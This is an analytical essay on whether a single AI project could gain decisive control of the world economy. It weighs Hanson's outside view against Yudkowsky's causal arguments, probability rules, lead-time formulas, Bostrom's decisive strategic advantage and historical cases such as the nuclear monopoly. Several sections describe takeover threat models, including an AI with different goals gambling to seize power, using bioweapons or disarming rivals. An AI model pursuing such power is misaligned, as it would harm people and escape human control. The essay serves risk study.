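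Large organisations are also hard to manage. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that a firm loses some control at every layer of its hierarchy. If each manager supervises seven people and a tenth of the remaining intention is lost at each step, the sixth layer down has about 118,000 workers, and only 53% of what the leaders intended reaches them. Distance made the loss of control worse. In the eighteenth century a letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, and the English East India Company's employees used the delay to enrich themselves.

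The telegraph cut that delay to hours by 1870. Much larger firms followed, but none came close to 1% of world output, so distance cannot be the main explanation. Conflicting interests and lost instructions are mostly problems of human staff, and AI systems that shared one set of goals might avoid them. They would have more trouble with Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning, which was that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, so a central office cannot gather it in time. Faster computers would help that office, but they would also make the economy it has to track more complicated.

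Rivals have often combined against a leader. European states formed one coalition after another against Napoleon until they beat him. Any group that grows large enough to frighten its rivals could face the same response, whether people or machines staff it. But this check is not reliable. In the third century BC the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals in China within about ten years, partly by keeping them from acting together. William Wohlforth and colleagues studied more than two thousand years of history and concluded in 2007 that balances of power failed about as often as they held. A coalition also has to notice the threat while its members can still do something about it, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would.

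Antitrust law applies only to firms. An American court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, but by then competitors had reduced its share of refining to about 64%. The law targets dominance of a particular market, so it does little to stop a firm from growing across many markets at once. It could restrain a company run by AI as well as one run by people, provided the government remained stronger than the company. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson imagines a leading AI company fighting antitrust cases in court while trying to make the government dependent on its services. He thinks the government would have strong security reasons to intervene. But if the government took over the company, the project would belong to a state, and antitrust law would no longer restrain it.

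The last obstacle is dependence on trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, since the work is spread over many countries and the most advanced machines for printing circuits come from one Dutch company, ASML. Davidson suggests that suddenly cutting off trade might temporarily reduce output by a factor of three. AI companies depend on others even more. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Amazon is its investor, lender, supplier, customer and competitor. A company could not easily end this dependence by buying what it needs. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so even a company spending $1 trillion a year would own only a tiny fraction of it.

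At least with present technology, the need to trade limits how large an organisation can grow, because even a well-run one without human staff would need chips, machines and electricity that others produce. This limit would disappear for a project whose robots could build everything it needed, including more robots. Trade also does not ensure that the gains are shared equally, since a supplier with no other customer may have to accept a poor price.

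### Ruling with a small share

None of these obstacles prevents a group from gaining control over economies much larger than its own. When Genghis Khan united the Mongols around 1206, they numbered perhaps a million, about a quarter of 1% of the world's people. By 1279 he and his successors had conquered lands with roughly a quarter of the world's people, though the empire had by then split into rival parts.

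The English East India Company is closer to an AI project, because it was a firm. It began with well under 1% of world output. At Plassey in 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal with about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000, after bribing one of the enemy commanders. Bengal had more than 20 million people, and the company used their taxes to pay for more soldiers, most of them Indian. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000. Its rise is probably the strongest historical evidence against Hanson's conclusion, since a single organisation with a modest advantage in weapons and finance took over most of a subcontinent.

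The company took about 60 years to do so, however, and it never became independent of the British state. Parliament began to supervise it in 1773 and took over its territories in 1858. No single government has ruled much more than a quarter to a third of the world's people.

From 1945 to 1949, the United States had the best opportunity of any country to conquer its rivals. It produced about a third of world output and was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not try, and it might not have succeeded, since it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947.

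## What a handful of past cases can support

No tribe, firm or state took over the world when humans spread, when farming began or when industry did. That is weak evidence that nobody will take it over next time, and the probability one gets from it depends mostly on what one believed before looking at history.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The standard tool for such a short record is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. If something has happened k times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at

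(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Here each transition is a trial, and the outcome is capture, meaning one group gains lasting control of the new economy. With no captures in three transitions, the chance of capture in the next one is 1/5, or 20%. Hanson also lists the arrival of animal brains as a transition, and with no captures in four, the chance is 1/6, or 17%. If the spread of humans counts as a capture, because one species replaced all the others, there is one capture in three transitions and the chance is 2/5, or 40%.

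The rule follows from two assumptions, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) sets out. Every transition has the same unknown chance θ of ending in capture, independently of the others, and before looking at history one considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Three transitions in a row would then pass without a capture with probability (1 − θ)³. Weighting each value of θ by that probability and taking the average gives

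∫θ(1 − θ)³dθ / ∫(1 − θ)³dθ = (1/20)/(1/4) = 1/5

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the same as if one had seen one capture and one non-capture before the record began. In a record of three transitions without a capture, the whole 20% comes from that imaginary capture.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history on which the sun had risen, so his rule gives a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it will fail to rise tomorrow. With so many days, the two imaginary ones his rule adds make no practical difference. Laplace knew that his figure suited only someone ignorant of astronomy. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) quotes his remark that the odds on a sunrise would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what regulates days and seasons.

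Laplace's rule gives an even chance that a single group will capture the first transition, which is hard to defend. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on when AI will match human abilities, Davidson found severe problems with using the rule for such forecasts. He proposed a family of rules that let the forecaster choose the probability for the first transition. If that probability is f and the rest of Laplace's rule is unchanged, the chance of capture after k captures in n transitions is (k + 1)/(n + 1/f).

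The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane changed the rule in another way. He gave a probability of one half to the hypothesis that there are no exceptions, and spread the other half evenly over the possible rates of exceptions, as Laplace had done with the whole. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), the chance that the next trial is an exception then shrinks with the square of the number of trials, to 1/(n + 2)² after n trials without one.

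| Starting assumption | No capture in three | No capture in four | One capture in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of capture in the first transition (Laplace) | 20% | 17% | 40% |
| 10% chance in the first transition | 7.7% | 7.1% | 15% |
| 1% chance in the first transition | 0.97% | 0.96% | 1.9% |
| 50% chance that capture never happens (Haldane) | 4% | 2.8% | 40% |

Someone who starts with an estimate of 1% for the chance of a capture is still at 0.97% after three transitions without one, so the history has barely changed their opinion. Under Haldane's rule, the answer changes tenfold depending on whether the spread of humans counts as a capture, because a single capture refutes the hypothesis that captures never happen. *A Natural Law of Succession* reports that critics have faulted Laplace's rule both for giving novel events too much probability and for giving them too little. It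 also raises the question of what induction is worth if it requires prior knowledge.

The percentages also don't show how uncertain θ is. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (2014) calculates the standard deviation that goes with the rule. For a six-sided die that may be loaded in any way and has never been thrown, each face gets a chance of 1/6, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Four transitions without a capture give θ exactly the same distribution, so after them we know about as much about the chance of capture as we do about that die's chance of landing on six. With three transitions, the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 1% to 53%.

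The rule uses only Hanson's claim that nobody captured everything. He also claims that the early movers' gains shrank each time, but this trend is weak evidence, because three unrelated numbers will come out in descending order one time in six. It is weaker still because he did not compare the same kind of group in each transition.

### Counting firms and years

Counting firm-years instead of transitions gives a much smaller probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has had 100 million firms in each of the past 100 years and that none of them took over. With those 10 billion firm-years, Laplace's rule gives a particular firm a chance of about 1 in 10 billion of taking over next year.

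If each of 100 million firms has a 1 in 10 billion chance of taking over, the chance that some firm will do so is about 1%. Treating the century as 100 yearly trials and ignoring the number of firms gives almost the same answer. The huge number of firms therefore makes takeover by a particular firm look unlikely, but it doesn't make takeover by some firm less likely. And the 1 in 10 billion figure applies to an AI developer only if we treat it as a random draw from a population that consists largely of shops, farms and builders.

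The firm-years are also far from independent. The reasons one firm did not take over the world in 1950 also applied to that firm in 1951 and to other firms. Every firm in 1950 relied on human workers, bought from other firms and was subject to a government. If those conditions prevented a takeover, all 10 billion firm-years amount to only one test of them.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this problem. If n observations from one group have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as

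n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10 billion firm-years shrink to about 100. With a correlation of 0.3 they shrink to about three. Nobody knows the right value of r, because nobody has seen a takeover and so nobody can say how far one firm's failure predicts another's.

Counting years is also difficult, because the answer depends on how long a trial lasts. With no record to go on, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first decade if the decade is one trial, 91% if each year is a trial and more than 99.9% if each day is. After ten years without a success, the chances for the next decade are 33%, 48% and 50% respectively. Epoch AI's *A time invariant version of Laplace's rule* also warns that the rule does particularly badly when the record is short but other knowledge suggests that a success would take a long time. DeepMind, one of the oldest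 leading AI laboratories, was founded in 2010, so the laboratories' record without a takeover is too short to be of much use.

### From 20% to below 1%

Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single hand-coded AI below 1%. He attributed a figure of over 10% to Yudkowsky, whose printed reply neither confirmed nor corrected it. Counting alone would give a 20% chance based on the three past transitions on Hanson's list, none of which led to a takeover. That estimate is within the range he attributed to Yudkowsky and well above his own.

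To get below 1% with Laplace's rule, Hanson would need 99 transitions without a capture. With Haldane's approach, three would be enough, but only for someone already about 83% sure that capture never happens.

These comparisons are a little unfair to Hanson, because his estimate covers only a sudden rise by a hand-coded AI, which is a narrower event than capture. Hanson thought that emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, would probably arrive before anyone wrote a comparable AI by hand. If hand-coded AI had one chance in three of driving the next transition, the 20% would fall to about 7%. Requiring the rise to be sudden lowers it further, but we can't tell by how much from a count of past transitions.

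Hanson's opinion of his own method is also relevant. His chance of between a quarter and a half that the growth series would not continue was his answer when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be by a next growth mode that was too fast, too slow or not exponential at all. It would be only "one or two bits of surprise", he said. (An event with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of a quarter carries two.)

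If a sudden takeover were impossible as long as the series continued, Hanson's total would be the chance that the series breaks multiplied by the chance of a takeover if it does. To keep the total below 1%, the chance of a takeover after a break would have to be below 4% if the chance of a break is 25%, and below 2% if it is 50%. We cannot estimate the chance of a takeover after a break from the growth record, because the record would no longer be a guide.

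So Hanson needs his theory of innovation, in which progress comes from many small improvements spread over a large community. In the 2008 posts he published with Yudkowsky, he described how tools sometimes improve one another in a burst, which he called a storm. He wrote that no more than three such storms in all of human history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy. In a later restatement, which a commenter quotes in *While I've written on this many times before*, Hanson concedes that each of those three revolutions probably came from a single underlying innovation. But he adds that these were the three biggest innovations ever, and that large parts of the world "exploded together".

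Their rarity is a good reason to doubt any particular team that claims to have found the next one, but it is less helpful once we assume the next one has arrived. Hanson thinks another transition may already be overdue, and if one comes, the only comparable cases are the same three. Whether a small team could keep such an innovation to itself then depends on how AI research works. Yudkowsky's estimate depends on theory at least as much, since he doesn't claim to have counted anything.

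### The dispute over the reference class

An outside view works best when it is obvious which cases to compare. Kahneman helped to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making, and his team expected to finish in about two years. Then one member recalled that around 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The project took eight years. Yudkowsky cited this case in his 2005 exchange with Hanson and said the outside view had worked because the reference class was obvious.

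Hanson had suggested that the reference class for advanced AI could be all events that somebody predicted while saying that nothing similar had ever happened. One could then check how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why he should use that class rather than, say, all predictions by people whose names end in N. He argued that someone who already has an answer in mind will find a class that supports it, and then remember the cases that fit.

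In his answer to Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that one can do statistics on any set of cases, and that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He had some evidence for this, because psychologists have found since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict as well as experts or better. He also quoted a warning from Kahneman and Lovallo's paper that people normally treat important decisions as unique even when they have useful statistics on similar ones. So his answer to anyone who says that AI is different is that people nearly always say this about their own case, and they are usually wrong.

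*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that the planning studies justify correcting project planners' estimates, because planners are known to be too optimistic, but don't give a general reason to extrapolate from one economic era to the next. This reading of the studies seems right. Nobody has measured whether people who reason about the details of AI tend to overestimate or underestimate the chance of a takeover, so we do not know which way to correct their estimates.

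By 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about which past events belong in the same class as AI. Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of problem. In the first, an engineer who understands every part can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one. In the second, a student predicting how long homework will take should look at how long the last few assignments took. In the third, the underlying causes change. He thought neither method works there, and the best one can do is reason about the new causes and draw rough conclusions where the arguments strongly favor one side. He called this the weak inside view. It might justify predicting that progress will speed up, but not that the doubling time will fall by half.

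Yudkowsky thought Hanson was applying the homework method to a problem where the causes change. Human brains running at a constant speed produced both farming and industry, and an AI that redesigns itself would not be limited in that way. He also objected to Hanson's use of the word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI alike, writing that anyone who accepts this grouping has accepted nearly the whole conclusion.

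Hanson answered that which description of a thing is useful depends on the question. We consider a hammer's weight and volume to work out the cost of carrying it, and its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall, but neither description is deeper than the other. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a system whose power depends mainly on what it knows suddenly starts growing faster. Hanson said that economists who study growth had spent decades testing ideas about systems like that, while Yudkowsky's ideas about "optimization" were largely his own and had no such record.

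Yudkowsky replied that even the hammer example depends on thinking about causes. A thin pin ten feet long has little weight or volume but is very awkward to carry, and we notice this by imagining someone trying to fit it into a toolbox. If picking the relevant features takes causal reasoning, a reference class can be no more reliable than that reasoning.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky called the resulting argument "reference class tennis". A LessWrong user named taw had classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%. Hanson classed it with farming and industry, and Yudkowsky said that, if forced to play, he would class it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design. Under Laplace's rule, the estimate depends heavily on which class is chosen. A hundred failed prophecies give a chance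 of about 1%, Hanson's three transitions give 20%, and Yudkowsky's two cases give 75% if both count as captures.

Hanson protested in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection, and that he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had. He proposed comparing the track records of the ideas each side relied on. This is a fair demand, and Yudkowsky has trouble meeting it. In 2008 he wondered how often his kind of causal reasoning had beaten a simple trend when the two disagreed, and admitted he found it hard to think of a case.

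### The Lucas critique

During the 1960s, many economists believed that governments could choose between inflation and unemployment. A graph called the Phillips curve showed that when one was high, the other tended to be low. But the graph covered a period when people set prices and wages expecting inflation to stay moderate. When American policymakers accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, firms and workers began to expect it and raised prices and wages accordingly. The pattern no longer held, and in the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together.

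The economist Robert Lucas drew a general lesson from this in 1976. A statistical pattern can hold for decades and still fail when someone changes the conditions that produced it. Predicting the effect of such a change requires modeling the causes that stay the same, such as what people want and what technology allows. Economists call these underlying causes microfoundations.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) applied the critique to AI forecasts. He recalled asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil had extended the line to the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the old rate should continue once such minds could design the chips. Kurzweil answered that the law would continue because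 of these minds.

Yudkowsky thought it more natural to assume that the doubling time depends on how fast human engineers work. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then start to run on those computers. The next doubling would take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on, so speed would become infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe that figure, but he argued that progress should at least be faster than the old trend, unless chips happened to become much harder to improve just as AI began to design them.

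The Phillips curve also helps to answer Hanson's demand for a track record. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps predicted its failure in the late 1960s by reasoning about what firms and workers would come to expect. Their prediction was mostly qualitative, as Yudkowsky says such predictions should be, and it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend. But Hanson could fairly claim the example as support for his own view. He says one should approach unfamiliar cases with ideas tested on many other problems, and Friedman and Phelps used ordinary economic ideas about prices and wages that had been tested in this way.

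The critique is also limited in a way that Yudkowsky's use of it can obscure, because it explains why a pattern may break but not in which direction. Replacing human workers with software might make it easier for the leader to pull ahead, or it might make the leader's methods easier to steal. If the old pattern no longer applies, Hanson loses evidence against a takeover, but that isn't evidence for one.

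### Testing whether AI is different

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offers an explanation for the shrinking advantage. He considers easier sharing of information and greater dependence on trade relatively robust trends, whereas the number of generations per doubling depends on how long a generation lasts. In Lucas's terms, these causes are the microfoundations of the pattern. The trend has some chance of continuing, whatever we call the next transition, if AI projects leak information and depend on suppliers as much as British cotton firms did. Otherwise, the three earlier cases give little reason to expect it to continue.

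Anyone who argues that AI will be different should therefore identify a difference in one of the causes that shaped earlier outcomes. Secrecy is a good candidate. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that farming and industrial methods were easy to copy, but that an AI is very hard to copy if the company keeps its code on its own servers. In the earlier transitions, groups that could learn the new methods generally fared better than groups that could not, although many European foragers lived beside farmers for centuries without taking up farming.

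The difference also has to affect the leader and its rivals unequally. If AI makes every project's research ten times as fast, the world changes enormously, but the leader's position relative to its rivals may stay the same. Faster thinking and the copying of software matter to a takeover only to the extent that the leader can use them sooner or better than everyone else.

Finally, each side should say in advance what it expects to see. In his paper, Yudkowsky asks modellers to state which past observations would prove their models wrong. He criticised Hanson's model of an economy of emulations because it increased the number of workers but left out better minds. He thought that such a model, taken literally, implies that enough chimpanzees could replace a human researcher. Hanson replied that every model leaves out important factors, and that leaving one out doesn't mean it is small. Yudkowsky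 agreed in general but thought this omission would predictably make the forecasts too low.

The most useful indicator of takeover risk is probably how long rivals take to match the leading AI system as AI does more of the research. If that delay, relative to the pace of progress, holds steady or shrinks even after AI does most of the work, that would suggest that the causes Hanson identified still operate. If the relative delay grows each time AI takes over more of the research, the leader is gaining from its own improvements in roughly the way Yudkowsky describes. A few years of this data would be better evidence about an AI takeover than another transition like farming, which would only lower the estimate under Laplace's rule from 20% to 17%.

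## How long a lead must last

Hanson estimates that the farming economy doubled every 909 years, so a village that learned to farm six months before its neighbours would have grown by only about 0.04% before they caught up. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, roughly his forecast for the next growth mode, output would grow about 8,000-fold in six months. Much faster growth therefore makes an ordinary lead dangerous if rivals take as long to copy an innovation as they do now, but Hanson assumes that they will copy faster too.

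### Hanson's three reasons

The first reason Hanson gives for the shrinking advantage, in *Outside View of Singularity*, is that the economy came to double in fewer human generations. Suppose an innovation lets the people who have it raise 1% more surviving children than everyone else, and only their descendants inherit it. At 29 years per generation, the hunting economy took about 7,700 generations to double, long enough for this group to replace everyone else. The farming economy doubled in about 31 generations, enough for the group to grow about 36% relative to the rest of the population. The industrial economy doubles in less than one generation, so the group's relative growth would be less than 1%.

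The comparison works only if early movers keep their advantage for about the same number of doublings each time. Hanson himself makes his argument conditional on this. He supposes that the time before others find similar innovations is "some fixed ratio of a doubling time", but he offers no evidence for it.

The historical record fits the assumption loosely. Farming began in southwest Asia between 500 and 3,500 years before it began in China, which is 0.5 to 4 doublings of the farming economy. By Rostow's dates, Britain industrialised about 50 years before France and Belgium. That is roughly one doubling if the economy doubled every 58 years, as in Hanson's four-term model, and about three if it doubled every 15. These ranges overlap, but they are so wide that many other rules would fit them too. The two cases also differ because farmers in China developed farming independently, while French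 manufacturers copied British machines.

Hanson's second reason is that people became better at sharing information, so an innovation can spread across the world without its inventors displacing everyone else.

His third reason is that regions came to depend on one another. Independent competitors can displace each other easily, but a region that ruins its suppliers or customers also hurts itself. As trade widens, the group that rises together gets larger, and a small part of that group has more trouble displacing the rest.

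The argument about generations may not hold for AI, since a program that takes an hour to copy could go through more than 300 generations in two weeks. Information sharing and trade matter more for a contest between AI projects, because sharing shortens the leader's head start and trade lets everyone else grow along with the leader.

### When a leader passes half of world output

A short calculation shows how long a head start would have to be. Suppose the leader begins with a share s of world output and doubles its output every T₁ years, while everyone else together doubles theirs every T₀ years. After t years, the leader's output has grown from s to s·2^(t/T₁), and everyone else's has grown from 1 − s to (1 − s)·2^(t/T₀). If the lead lasts L years before the others reach the same growth rate, the leader passes half of world output when

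L(1/T₁ − 1/T₀) > log₂((1 − s)/s)

The left-hand side is the number of doublings the leader gains on the rest of the world before its lead ends, and the right-hand side is the number it needs. A leader with 25% of world output needs 1.6 doublings, while one with 0.1% needs about 10.

The table gives the lead each starter would need if everyone else kept doubling every 15 years.

| Starting share of world output | Leader doubles every two weeks | Every month | Every year |
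|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the United States) | 3.2 weeks | 1.6 months | 1.7 years |
| 0.1% (a very large firm) | 20 weeks | 10 months | 10.7 years |
| 0.06% (Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, at a yearly rate) | 21 weeks | 10.8 months | 11.5 years |
| 0.0008% (a team producing $1 billion a year) | 34 weeks | 17 months | 18 years |

Starting small lengthens the required lead less than one might expect. The very large firm is 250 times smaller than the United States, but if it doubles every month, it needs only about eight more months. The growth rate matters far more. It is fairly ordinary for a firm to keep an innovation from its rivals for ten months, but keeping one for 10.7 years would be remarkable.

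Hanson's assumption removes this effect of speed. If the lead always lasts r doublings of the leader's economy, then L = r·T₁, and the condition becomes

r(1 − T₁/T₀) > log₂((1 − s)/s)

Once the leader grows much faster than everyone else, the left-hand side is r. A leader that stays ahead for two doublings quadruples its output relative to the others, so it reaches half of world output only if it began with more than a fifth. The United States exceeds that threshold, but no AI company comes close. The threshold is the same whether the economy doubles every year or every week.

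So the dispute over speed is largely about whether a lead lasts for a fixed number of economic doublings or a fixed number of months. If it lasts for a fixed number of doublings, Hanson is right that a faster transition need not be more unequal. But if rivals still need six months to catch up when the leader's economy doubles every month, the leader could start with as little as 1.6% of world output and finish with half.

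### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the leader's whole economy switches to the new growth rate at once. But America's quarter of world output includes hospitals, restaurants and farms, whose output would not start doubling every month with a better AI. If only 1% of American output grew at the new rate, the country would need a lead of about 7.7 months to pass half of world output, instead of 1.6. A leader also has to sell what it makes. If it produced a thousand times as much software as before, the price of software would collapse, and its share of world output would rise by much less than a thousandfold.

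It also keeps both growth rates constant. A growth rate that keeps rising would help whoever is ahead. But the rest of the world would be unlikely to keep its old pace while trading with a much faster-growing economy. Suppose enough of the new methods leaked out that everyone else's output doubled every two years while the leader's doubled every year. The firm with 0.1% of world output would then need a lead of 20 years instead of 10.7.

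In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, Katja Grace (2014) observed that until an AI system does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from outside the project. That suggests the outside world is improving about as fast then.

In the same discussion, Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive. It would still account for only a modest fraction of world output (about 8% today). If it became only 1,000 times as productive, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a firm that dominated the economy was much more likely to have its property confiscated than to start seizing everyone else's. The formula leaves out governments, so it can't represent either possibility.

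Another participant replied that a project does not need half of world output if it can gain control of a small but well-chosen part, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere. Others pointed to Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Critics answered that both conquests depended heavily on epidemics and large numbers of local allies. That is true, but the examples are still relevant because an AI system might find allies too.

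*Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* develops this objection with the example of an AI that is better at making biological weapons than people are at defending against them, but only moderately good at production and logistics. Such a system might devastate human society with a small advantage in one field. But it would have to be able to rebuild afterwards, since it would gain little by killing the people who ran the power stations it depended on. A project of this kind needs much less than half of world output, but it still needs an economy of some size that works without people, which is a demanding condition today.

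If the danger is an attack, the relevant race is between the attack and the defence. *The polarity problem* models this race with three quantities: the time an AI needs to develop an attack, the time its target needs to develop a defence, and how far the target lags behind the attacker. If the attack takes three months and the defence takes two, an attacker more than a month ahead will be ready first. The calculation does not include growth in output, although a larger economy would presumably shorten both times.

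### Lags in past technology races

To estimate how long leads usually last, Bostrom looked at technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. He compared the lags between leader and follower with possible lengths of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Each of his six lags appears below with the smallest starting share of world output that would let a leader with that lag pass half of the total, if everyone else's output doubled every 15 years.

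| Technology | Lag behind the leader | Share needed if the leader doubles every month | Share needed if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human spaceflight | 1 month | 33% | 49% |
| Satellite launch | 4 months | 6% | 45% |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months | 6% | 45% |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 months | Almost zero | 13% |
| Atomic bomb | 49 months | Almost zero | 7% |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months | Almost zero | 4% |

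With a lead of 36 months and a doubling time of one month, anyone starting with almost zero output, about $2,000 a year, would pass half of world output. Something would stop them first, such as a shortage of land, energy or metal, so the formula is not much use when a long lead is combined with very fast growth.

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of important technology projects. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together. For a takeoff of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

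Six races between two superpowers are a small and selective sample. Both sides had enormous budgets, and the laggard often had help from spies or published research. It also knew from the leader's success that the technology was possible. Projects with less money or worse information might take longer to catch up. But these technologies required reactors, rockets and test sites, which take time to build. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer analogy to AI. British government cryptographers had found two of the main ideas behind public-key encryption by the early 1970s, several years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. Secrecy can therefore preserve a lead for some years even when a discovery requires no factory.

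Over longer periods, Bostrom's historical examples are consistent with Hanson's account. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans took about a thousand years to learn how to make porcelain. Lags have shortened as growth has sped up. Humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across most of the world, while farming took thousands and industry took hundreds.

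Bostrom doubted that lags between projects could keep shortening indefinitely. Some projects will have better staff or happen to choose a better approach, and a rival may need many months to switch to that approach even if it can watch what the leader is doing. If lags have a minimum of several months and doubling times do not, Hanson's fixed ratio between the two will eventually stop holding. One reply is that those months are the time human engineers need. A rival whose own AI does most of its engineering might switch in days, provided it already has such an AI when it needs to switch.

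A lead can also become harder to close as it grows. Bostrom compares the follower to a racing cyclist who drops too far back to be sheltered by the riders in front. A project that far behind may no longer understand the leader's methods, or may lack the equipment to use them. An AI system would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire. This would weaken the information sharing that Hanson's argument relies on.

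Two projects can go through a takeoff at the same time and still end up very far apart. In Bostrom's example, the leader starts six months ahead of its rival. Each project's AI system takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, then three more to reach strong superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months short of the point where its own progress accelerates. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

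The disagreement has continued since *Superintelligence* was published in 2014. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" on which the first actor to automate AI research could turn even a small lead into one that nobody can overcome. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage may require a lead large enough to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, and that such a lead would be hard to establish. It also argues that states falling behind would consider sabotage or military attack. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that recent advantages in AI have eroded quickly. Bostrom's example could be consistent with that evidence, because his leader and its rival look fairly close until just before the end.

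### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had the atomic bomb for 49 months before the Soviet Union did, the best-known case of a state having a decisive weapon to itself. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* uses this case to explain why a country that reached superintelligence first might be tempted to act before its rivals caught up. It adds that John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947. Bertrand Russell, better known as a peace campaigner, also argued for threatening or launching a first strike.

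The American government tried a milder approach with the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he expected the American side to outvote him.

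One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs it had used. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, that it had a good air force in 1945, and that losing a few cities might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. A third added that such domination would have been very difficult to maintain. The small American stockpile supports the sceptics. The United States had perhaps 50 bombs in 1948 and 170 in 1949, so its monopoly was nearly over before it had enough for a large war.

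The United States also didn't know how long its lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The first Soviet test came less than two months later. A leader may wait too long to use its lead if it overestimates it, or attack unnecessarily if it underestimates it.

The American nuclear monopoly is weaker evidence about economic growth, because the bomb did not speed up the American economy. The United States had 27% of world output and a lead of 49 months. To pass half of world output in that time, its economy would have had to double about every 2.4 years, and no large economy has grown that fast for so long.

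*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* calls it implausible that several groups could each hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times without any of them using it to secure lasting influence. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. If the bomb gave it a decisive strategic advantage, those years may be a counterexample. If not, they show that even a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon can fall short of one. Both readings give Hanson some support, but if only restraint prevented American domination, the outcome with AI depends on whether whoever leads in AI is equally restrained.

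Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI system might use a lead to take power even if a human government would be reluctant to. States rarely risk everything for a chance of a much larger gain, while an AI system with different goals might accept the gamble. Human conspirators also have to worry about one another. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, a smaller group among the 60 can do the same to its partners, so all of them have some reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single AI system would not have this problem, though a large collection of copies might. Finally, nuclear conquest would have killed a horrific number of people, while a leader with enough of a technological advantage might disarm its rivals without killing anyone.

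### Kokotajlo's thirty years

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, later a prominent AI forecaster, argued that even people who expect AI progress to be gradual and widely shared should not ignore Bostrom's fast takeoff. He started from Christiano's claim that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even if that was right, he put the chance that a single project or AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

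Kokotajlo began by comparing states with chess players. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have been rated at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought Germany in 1939 could have beaten the whole world of about 1910.

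If he is right, a great power could have taken over the world in the industrial era by getting 30 years ahead of everyone else. None did, because several powers stayed close to the front and kept one another in check. But if progress runs 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead should give the same advantage that a 30-year lead would have given then. At 100 times, a lead of about 0.3 years should be enough. He considered leads of that length fairly common among technology projects.

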